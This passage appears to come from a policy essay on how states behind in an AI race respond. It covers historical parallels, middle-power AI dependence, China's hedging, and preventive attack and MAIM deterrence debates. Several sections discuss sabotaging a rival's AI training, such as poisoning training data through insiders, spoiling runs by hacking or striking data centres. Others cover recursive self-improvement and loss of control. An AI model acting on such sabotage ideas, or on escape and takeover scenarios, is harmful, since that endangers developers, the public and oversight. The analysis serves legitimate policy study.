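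The British case also suggests that a state gets better terms if it first shows it can do much of the work itself. American cooperation returned only after Britain had built its own bombs, and Britain could use Polaris missiles only because it had warheads and submarines for them. A country with good AI engineers and a decent model of its own may have a similar advantage over one that can offer only money.

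### Countries that gave up the bomb

Several of the countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear members after 1968 could have built a bomb, though the race models treat the non-nuclear members as states that gave up because they were far behind. Sweden is the best example of giving up while staying independent. It belonged to no alliance and had worked towards a weapon since the 1940s, but it dropped the idea and signed in 1968. Swedish planners still quietly counted on Western help if the Soviet Union attacked.

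West Germany and Japan were under American nuclear protection when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976. In the late 1960s Japanese officials secretly commissioned a study of whether Japan should have its own bomb. The study concluded that Japan could build a few, but that doing so would isolate the country without making it safer. South Korea's restraint was more obviously conditional. After the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme, and he gave it up only under heavy American pressure.

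India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built bombs. All three had hostile neighbours and no firm guarantee from a nuclear power. Whether a state stopped or carried on was therefore more closely related to the threats it faced and the protection it had than to its technical ability, as Walt would expect.

The treaty also gave each member some assurance that its neighbours would stop too. A country that gives up frontier AI today has no such assurance. It would also lose more. A country without a bomb can still build cars and hospitals as well as anyone, but a country without good AI might not.

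### Japan's smaller fleet

Japan's acceptance of a smaller navy is closer to the main question, because Japan trailed a rival and both sides could measure the gap in tons. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60 percent as much. Japanese planners had wanted 70 percent, which they thought was the minimum needed to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific.

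The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, settled for 60 percent because he did not think Japan could win a building race against a much richer country. The navy was already taking about a third of the government's budget. In return for Japan's restraint, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including those in the Philippines and Hong Kong, so a smaller fleet could still defend Japan's home waters. The Americans had an advantage in the bargaining because their codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew Japan would accept 60 percent if pressed.

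A group of officers led by Admiral Katō Kanji saw the lower ratio Japan accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty as a humiliation from the start. In 1930 the government accepted limits on cruisers and smaller ships over the objections of the naval staff. That November an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, which set it against the United States and strengthened the officers' case for a larger fleet. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

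The United States was still far richer than Japan when Japan left the naval treaties, and in 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the American fleet by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match. Katō Tomosaburō's estimate had been right. But power had passed to people who wanted an empire in China and who cared more about the insult in the ratio than about what Japan had received for accepting it. When a state accepts an inferior position because its government calculates that doing so is worthwhile, the deal is likely to last only as long as people who accept that calculation stay in power.

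The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the United States from pulling further ahead of Japan, and no agreement does the same for a trailing state in AI. Without that limit, even Katō Tomosaburō would have found it hard to defend accepting 60 percent of American capital ship tonnage.

### What middle powers have done about AI

Most countries trail in AI by more than China does. The larger ones, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Canada, are usually called middle powers. The United States and China host about 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* (2026). In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from all other countries combined. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no middle power can match either country on its own. Middle-power governments do not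 dispute their inferiority and mostly argue about how much dependence to accept.

Some trailing states have chosen to rely on a superpower's technology. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips. In other states, people have built on Chinese open-weight models, often without any government decision. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also selling AI services abroad, especially in emerging markets.

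A state that buys its AI risks being cut off by the supplier. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recalls that Ukrainian sea drones lost their Starlink connection on the way to attack Russian ships in 2022, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate the service there. Nearly four years later, at the White House's request, the satellite firm Planet Labs stopped releasing images of the Iran war zone except case by case. Hosting a superpower's computers can also draw attacks from its enemies, as when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates.

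The sharpest warning to states that side with the leader came in 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that the motive was domestic cybersecurity and that Washington had not seriously considered the effect on its allies. Britain had a similar experience when the US cancelled the Skybolt missile in 1962, but Macmillan negotiated a better replacement, Polaris, at Nassau. It isn't clear what a middle power could offer Washington today in return for a guarantee of access.

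One response is "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under national control. India chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 to build a national model, and South Korea picked five teams that August to compete to build one. Gupta points out that such programmes still depend on foreign chips and often on foreign models and cloud services, so they reduce dependence but don't end it. Leicht dismisses half-measures as "sovereignty theatre". He thinks a country that wants real independence has to pay for a frontier model, whatever the cost, but he considers secure access to American AI the better outcome if the country can get it.

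His all-or-nothing view is right if the best model brings a decisive advantage. If it does not, a modest national model is useful, as Britain's warheads were. The country can use it for the most sensitive government work and as something to bargain with.

Joint action has been popular in speeches and proposals. ECFR wants the European Union to start a club with countries such as Canada, India and Japan to share the cost of frontier development. *Digital swing states* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, proposes that India, France and Japan form a group that could threaten to switch suppliers if Washington restricted access. The group would follow the example of Airbus, through which European countries broke the American hold on airliners. But Airbus had years to develop each aircraft, while a club of governments would have to agree on a new AI model every few months.

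Chinese open-weight models make the threat to switch more credible, because nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded. But the developer could keep the next version closed.

In October 2026, 20 countries and the EU jointly called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Norway and Finland led the effort and that Britain did not sign. The United Arab Emirates signed despite depending on American chips, which is consistent with Walt's finding that aid alone rarely makes an ally loyal. The statement does not commit its signatories to any spending, so it is weak evidence that middle powers will balance together.

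### Is China accepting second place?

Beijing talks more about industrial uses of AI than about AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) lists efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines as the main fields in which Chinese industry competes instead. This focus could mean that Beijing has settled for less, that it has a different idea of what matters, or that it is buying time.

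China is clearly trying to compete. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Chinese robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At a Fortune (2025) conference, the technology analyst Rui Ma described robotics as the centre of Chinese activity.

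Local subsidies show that officials value industrial use of AI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) reports that the city of Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for making a model open, and five times as much for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. The national AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI to reach 70 percent "deep integration" in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials probably can't measure such targets precisely, but the plan clearly aims for widespread adoption.

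China's chip policy does not fit the claim that Beijing has accepted a trailing position in AI, because a government that had accepted dependence on the leader would have little reason to fund its own chip industry. Chan compares China's chip effort to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American controls.

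The timing of China's emphasis on AI applications supports the idea that Beijing has a different view of what matters. Its 2015 Internet Plus plan already stressed putting AI into cars, factories and homes, seven years before the United States restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, so the emphasis did not begin as a response to those restrictions. Many influential Chinese thinkers compare AI to electricity, which made fortunes for those who found uses for it. Others believe that robots learning from the physical world offer a better route to AGI than ever-larger language models. American Affairs argues that Beijing made a sincere judgement about where the benefits will come from. But China's 2017 plan also spoke of winning a first-mover advantage, so Beijing has cared about being first as well.

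Limited resources explain much of how Chinese companies compete. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A developer with less to spend has good reason to make its models cheap to run, and to give them away to win users who would otherwise pay for better ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began releasing some of its best ones openly. Baidu's change looks more like a response to competition than a result of its beliefs about the future of AI.

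The case for buying time depends on chips. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term but perhaps speed up its chip industry later. In that case, cheap, widely used models would keep Chinese firms in business and foreign developers loyal until China's own chips are ready. There is little evidence that anyone in Beijing planned this, though it would be a sensible strategy. American Affairs argues that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach and is letting several run at once, which fits the spread of its spending better than a master plan would.

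Beijing is probably hedging. Its interest in AI applications is old and seems sincere, the chip shortage made applications more attractive, and its chip programme keeps open the option of competing for the frontier later. RAND expected China to remain "at least a close second", a position that lets a government put off that decision. A larger chip supply would help show whether the focus on adoption comes from conviction or from the shortage. Using most of the new chips to serve factories and customers would suggest conviction, while using them for much larger training runs would suggest that Chinese companies had focused on adoption for lack of chips.

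China's position in robotics and autonomous driving may also depend more on frontier AI than it appears to. Chan considers Google's Waymo and Tesla the leaders in autonomous driving, and says American firms are pioneering the best AI models for robots, although they may struggle to match Chinese factories in building the machines. If better models turn out to matter more than cheaper hardware, the AI gap that China has tried to get around will put it behind in robotics too. If real-world data matters more, as the commission's paper suggests it may, the millions of machines China has in use could give it an advantage that American companies can't easily copy.

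## Why might a trailing state threaten or attack the leader's AI projects?

Beijing seems to be hedging, which makes sense while second place is bearable and the gap might still close. A government that came to see second place as unbearable and the gap as permanent could try to slow the leader down by damaging its AI projects or threatening to. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that a state attacks now because it expects to be much weaker later. Political scientists find preventive attacks puzzling because both sides could usually do better by making a deal than by fighting.

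### Why the leader's promises may not be enough

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes how a commitment problem can lead to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is almost always some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. But even if a state that is growing stronger sincerely offers generous terms, nothing stops it from demanding better ones for itself once it is strong enough to impose them. A declining state that foresees this may fight while it still has a chance.

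As an illustration, suppose two states dispute something that yields one unit of value a year for ten years. In a war, each would lose 2 units, and the winner would take the whole yield. The trailing state has an even chance of winning today, but the leader's AI will cut that to 10 percent from next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3 to each side. Both would prefer a deal that gave the trailing state 40 percent of the yield every year, which is worth 4 to the trailing state and 6 to the leader. But from the second year on, the trailing state could expect to lose more from fighting than it would gain, so the leader could stop sharing. The trailing state can count on at most the first year's unit, so it attacks because fighting now is worth 3.

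Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large and rapid shift in power underlies several explanations of war. In the example, a fall from 50 to 45 percent would not be enough to cause one. The trailing state could still threaten to fight in the second year, when a war would be worth 9 × 0.45 − 2 = 2.05 to it, so the leader would have to give it at least that much. Together with the first year's unit, that makes peace worth up to 3.05, slightly more than fighting at once. If war cost 5 units instead of 2, the trailing state would gain nothing by fighting and would let the leader pull away. Nuclear weapons have roughly this effect as long as both sides can still use them.

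Superintelligence could make the shift in power enormous and cancel the effect of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if an American project could plausibly break nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would be rational to see it as a threat to their existence. They point out that American advocates of racing have given both countries reason to worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Even a leading state with gentler plans would have trouble proving them, and an American president cannot commit the next one to them.

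### When an attack would pay

The trailing state's decision can be put crudely as an inequality. An attack pays when

π × q × L > c.

Here π is the chance that the rival gains dominance if left alone, q is the chance that the attack prevents this, L is the loss if the rival dominates, and c is the expected loss from attacking, mostly through retaliation. The values in the table are again invented, with L at 100 and c at 30 for a missile strike on data centres and 2 for covert sabotage.

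| Chance of dominance, π | Chance the attack works, q | Gain, π × q × L | Does a strike pay? | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 18 | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 48 | Yes | Yes |

A strike is worthwhile only if the government is both badly frightened and fairly confident that it will work. At π = 0.3, even a strike that was certain to succeed would only break even, with a gain of 30 and a loss of 30. Sabotage needs only a 7 percent chance of success to be worthwhile at π = 0.3, and only 3 percent at π = 0.8. If governments reason at all like this, a trailing state would try sabotage long before it considered missiles.

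Sabotage may be the better choice even when a strike would have a positive net gain. At π = 0.8, sabotage with a 30 percent chance of working would have a net gain of 24 − 2 = 22, compared with 48 − 30 = 18 for the strike. A state could therefore begin with sabotage and launch missiles only if sabotage failed.

Against a nuclear-armed leader, the trailing state's expected loss from attacking, c, depends mostly on the risk of escalation. If domination counts as a loss of 100 and nuclear war would be just as bad, a c of 30 corresponds to a 30 percent chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman accept that full-scale nuclear retaliation would be as great a threat as the leader's superintelligence. But an attacker might believe that it could keep the conflict limited, whether it used hackers, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They add that having a non-nuclear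 option could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack seems less likely to bring full retaliation.

Proof of inferiority raises π if the government thinks a lead in AI tends to grow into dominance. But a wide gap may also lower q, since the leader has better defensive systems and may finish its project before the attacker is ready. So proof of being far behind could make an attack more tempting but less practical.

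### Which beliefs raise the odds

The most careful study of this question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which pressure to attack might lead to war, and identify four variables: what kind of shift in power a state expects, how well the available ways of preventing it would work, what those would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to π and L, q, and c. The fourth matters because a state that expects war in any case doesn't expect to avoid it by waiting.

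According to passages quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a trailing state has time to catch up and less reason to panic. Burdette and Demelash suggest that a state might risk an attack if it believed both that AGI would leave it at the mercy of enemies "committed to their destruction" and that it could use force without setting off a general war.

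Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, and find that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings. A state that already has AGI would be attacking rivals without it, which should make success more likely and retaliation less frightening, whereas a trailing state would be attacking a rival with better systems than its own.

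It therefore matters which country leads. If China were ahead in AI, the trailing United States would have the larger air force and navy and a network of allied bases near China. That might raise q and lower c, though China could still respond with nuclear weapons. A trailing China would be much less able to reach American data centres by conventional means.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked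 nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Analysts also disagree about the size of L. Some fear that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts this because he thinks a nuclear state could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a nuclear-armed trailing state could lose markets and influence to the leader, but the leader could not conquer it. For China and Russia, L would then be well below the total loss assumed in the case for a strike. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make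 states quick to shoot in a crisis.

### The case for sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an American strategy centred on sabotage. They describe a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They hope the threat of sabotage will discourage such bids, much as the threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack.

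The strongest part of their argument doesn't depend on whether a rival can control the superintelligence it builds. A rival that keeps control may be able to dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger, including its allies. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that governments need no special foresight to acquire the means to do so, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their computers even when little is at stake.

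The leader's projects are also hard to protect. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja write that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get into an underground data centre.

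Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond by escalating in steps. A state begins with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and where. It can then sabotage the project covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data or by having hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model disappoints. They compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Next, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and after that it can attack physically. As a last resort, it can threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

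The ladder is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which cheap, deniable measures become worthwhile at a much lower level of fear than missiles do. MAIM's prediction that trailing states will spy on and probe the leader's projects is hard to fault. It is much more doubtful that threats of sabotage would make a leader hold back.

### Objections to MAIM

One objection is that a trailing state would have great difficulty knowing when the critical moment to attack had come. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made this argument in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr develops it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer the leader absolute dominance or the trailing state an obvious time to strike.

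Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a trailing state could set its threshold at intelligence recursion, meaning recursive self-improvement without human involvement. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they argue that a threat doesn't need a precise one. American generals, for example, have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

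The reply works better for power grids than for AI research, because both sides notice a blackout, whereas AI companies are automating their research bit by bit. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably under way already, because AI agents do so much of the programming. A rule against fully autonomous research would leave a trailing state arguing about whether 60 or 80 percent automation counts. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also warned that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if it turns out to be fast.

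An attacker also has to see what the leader is doing. Rehman and colleagues doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. Jason Ross Arnold similarly objected that AI development is hard to observe from outside and might jump suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anybody adopts their strategy. They recommend data centre inspections and other ways of checking what a rival is doing.

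That is a fair point, but the strategy still depends on openness that the leader has little reason to offer, especially about its unreleased models. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states to accept inspections. It might, but a state that fears sabotage also has a good reason not to tell its rival where its most important computers are.

It is unclear how many sites an attacker would have to hit. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, while Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed the few largest data centres are. They seem to be considering attacks with different aims. Interrupting one training run might require disabling only one or two sites, but an attacker that wanted to keep the leader from ever finishing would have to destroy much of the industry and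 keep doing so.

The leader's AI projects may be most vulnerable through their chip supply. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan. A trailing China could do more damage there than to data centers in Virginia or Texas, and an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. An attack would also hurt China's own companies, which use smuggled and rented chips from the same factories, but a state that had lost hope of catching up might accept that loss.

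Another objection, from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence work, because a sabotaged state might not know whom to blame and might not retaliate reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, since the saboteur acts first and a leader can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They are right that the threat does not require attribution, but the difficulty of attribution also makes sabotage less risky for the trailing state, and therefore more frequent. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, which gave both a reason to wait, while MAIM rewards whoever moves early enough.

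The most damaging objection is that the threat of attack may not deter the leader. Rehman and colleagues point out that the leader loses its project whether it gives it up or the trailing state destroys it. Racing is then the better choice, since the attack might fail. Abecassis argued that an attack would not hurt a determined leader enough to stop it. Mazarr adds that a leader that finishes before the attack arrives can prevent it, which gives the leader another reason to hurry.

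Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A state could threaten only projects that use the most dangerous methods, above all recursion, and leave other AI work alone. The leader would then be choosing between a fast project that might be sabotaged and a slower one that would not, and might well prefer the slower one. This is a good answer to the objection that the leader loses a project equally whether it is attacked or abandoned, but it works only if the trailing state can see enough of the leader's work to tell the two kinds of project apart. They also say that a leader would have to spend heavily on protection against sabotage, leaving less for research.

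The two camps also give opposite advice on spending on protection. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its data centres so that an attack would not be worth making, and to make commitments not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with defences against AI-enabled weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening data centres in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Once complete, hardening lowers q in the inequality, which makes an attack less attractive. But during construction, the trailing state can see that q is about to fall and has a reason to attack before it does. Gradual dispersal, which companies are already doing as they look for electricity, probably carries less of that risk than a sudden move underground.

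### Sabotage as the expected outcome

Game theorists disagree about whether states would drift into sabotage even without a deterrence strategy. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. In this version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other.

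Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because it usually helps cooperation in games of this kind by letting players punish a cheat in the next round. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as AI misuse or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

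A prisoner's dilemma assumes that each side gains from sabotage, so the first result mostly restates Root's view of the gains and losses rather than testing it. State behavior offers a rough check. Espionage and cyberattacks between the United States and China are routine, but the closest thing to sabotage of AI training in the public record is probably the American agencies' advice that companies alter the answers they give suspected distillers. In that case the leader was interfering with the trailing state. A successfully sabotaged training run would look much like an ordinary failure, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence against the model.

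Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and holding back, and they reach a more hopeful result. They think superintelligence is so dangerous, even to the winner, that each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. They call this a trust dilemma, and the remedy is verification. They disagree with Root about what happens to a state that acts against a rival that is holding back. Root's first game is the better description if the state gains a safe lead, and Katzke and Futerman's is better if the state runs a serious risk of losing control of its own system.

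Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a leader that races, because the trailing state can keep pace if its spies get into the leader's project but may attack if they can't. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Nobody has tested the claim, but it suggests that better security could make an attack more likely by stopping the trailing state from copying the leader's AI.

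According to Katzke and Futerman, a leader could race without much risk of war if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence means, if it concealed its progress, or if its rivals thought they had a good enough chance of winning themselves. They think concealment is unlikely because a project would need so much electricity, construction and hiring. The last condition fits a trailing state six to eight months behind better than one years behind, but such a close race would still tempt both states to skimp on safety. To support their concern about war, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up fighting, though the players were volunteers, not governments.

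### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest real cases are attacks on other countries' nuclear programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) covers the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked such a programme or seriously considered it. Attacks or serious plans for them were more likely if the two states had already had a violent conflict, if the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests differed sharply. This agrees with Walt's view that states respond to threats more than to power alone.

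China and the United States fought each other in Korea and differ on a great deal, so the first and third conditions hold whichever of them is ahead. The second condition, which concerns the target's government, would make an American attack on a leading Chinese programme more likely but does not apply to a Chinese attack on an American one.

In past attacks on nuclear programmes, the attackers were usually the stronger side. Allied commandos and bombers attacked the heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1943, when Germany was losing the war. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 and joined Israel in bombing Iranian ones in June 2025. American officials discussed crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, a precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, and Soviet officials considered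 it in 1969, but neither government went ahead.

Weaker or roughly equal states have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes less often, and with less success, than stronger states. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, early in their war, and did little damage. In 1991, while an American-led coalition was bombing Iraq, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed. Both attackers were already at war, and no state at peace is known to have struck the nuclear programme of a clearly stronger rival. This supports Burdette and Demelash's finding that force is more likely to protect a monopoly than to prevent one.

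Most attacks on nuclear programs delayed them without ending them. After the attack on its Osirak reactor, Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret and expanded it from a few hundred people to several thousand. The program ended only with Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed. Stuxnet broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and installed many more. American officials' estimates of how far the 2025 bombing set back Iran's program ranged from a few months to two years. The main exception is Syria, which did not rebuild its reactor.

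Delay might be worth more to a trailing state in AI than it was to these attackers. Israel wanted Iraq never to have a bomb, so a delay only postponed the danger. A state seven months behind could take the lead if it held up its rival for a year and kept its own work going. But the leader could respond in kind, and an exchange of attacks on data centres might hurt China more, because it has a sixteenth of the leader's compute and probably depends on fewer large data centres.

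Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, but this was part of a war with the United States, and nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to prevent American AGI. The attacks show that a much weaker state can damage data centres its enemy has built within range, and the American campus in Abu Dhabi would be easier to reach than any site in Texas.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's war on the United States is the clearest example of a weaker state attacking a stronger one because it expected its position to worsen. By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had left the naval treaties that once limited the American fleet. In July its troops moved into southern Indochina. Washington froze Japanese assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. The United States had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, and Japan had less than two years' worth in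 storage.

Japanese planners knew that Japan was weaker than the United States and that the gap was growing. The navy calculated that its strength would fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's in 1941 to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, as the ships Congress had approved in 1940 entered service. In September 1941 the chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, compared Japan to a seriously ill patient who would slowly decline without an operation and might be saved by a very dangerous one, and he did not claim to be sure of victory.

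On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Japan's leaders, who did not expect to conquer the United States, hoped to cripple the fleet for long enough to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, build a ring of island defences, and then negotiate with an enemy that had lost the will to fight. The attack sank or damaged eight battleships, but the Americans returned six of them to service. The aircraft carriers were at sea and escaped the attack. American shipyards went on building the fleet that Japan had feared, and Japan surrendered in August 1945.

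Japan's leaders saw π in the inequality as close to 1, because they thought the United States would be able to dictate terms to them within two or three years if they did nothing. They also thought conflict was more or less inevitable, as Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable requires. They were mainly wrong about q and c, since they overestimated how much a single blow could achieve and underestimated how angrily the Americans would react. They had accurate figures on the fleets and attacked anyway.

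Japan's attack was not aimed at a technology, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Japan would have found it much harder to underestimate the consequences of attacking a nuclear-armed country. Japan could also have given in, but Washington wanted it out of China, and the army refused to accept that. Fearon's problem applied too, because many Japanese officers believed that if Japan gave way once, a stronger America would demand more.

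The AI case most resembles Japan's when there is a deadline. Japan's navy burned oil every day that the government hesitated, so waiting meant losing the ability to fight. American chip controls put pressure on China but do not impose a similar deadline, because Chinese factories make more AI chips each year and the chips the country already has keep working. A Chinese government that expects its position to improve has reason to wait. If it came to believe that the United States was about to start recursive AI self-improvement that China could neither copy nor match, its position would be more like Japan's.

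## What did the Soviet Union do when its missile inferiority was made public in 1961?

Japan's leaders in 1941 had calculated how far behind they would fall. Soviet leaders in 1961 also knew they had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, but they had spent four years claiming the opposite. That October the American government publicly contradicted them, based on satellite photographs. This is probably the closest historical match to confirmed inferiority in AI, because the leading state set out to show its rival, and everybody else, that the rival was behind.

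### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket six weeks later. Khrushchev then boasted that Soviet factories turned out rockets like sausages, and in January 1960 he announced that missiles would let him cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men. Days later his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, claimed that Soviet nuclear forces were already large enough to destroy any attacker completely, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Strength "Not Reduced"*.

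Boasting about missiles cost much less than building them, and Khrushchev could press his demands harder while the West thought the Soviet Union was ahead. Since November 1958 he had been demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin, an enclave inside communist East Germany.

American agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The first three rows of the table show their 1960 forecasts, as listed in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last two rows show their estimates from September 1961.

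| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| All other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles of its own, gave the highest figures both times. Eisenhower's secret U-2 photographs could not settle the question, because they covered only part of the Soviet Union. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap".

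### What the satellites showed

U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down. That August the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite, and the satellites soon photographed far more Soviet territory than the planes had. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that the missile gap favoured the United States. McNamara embarrassed the White House by telling reporters so.

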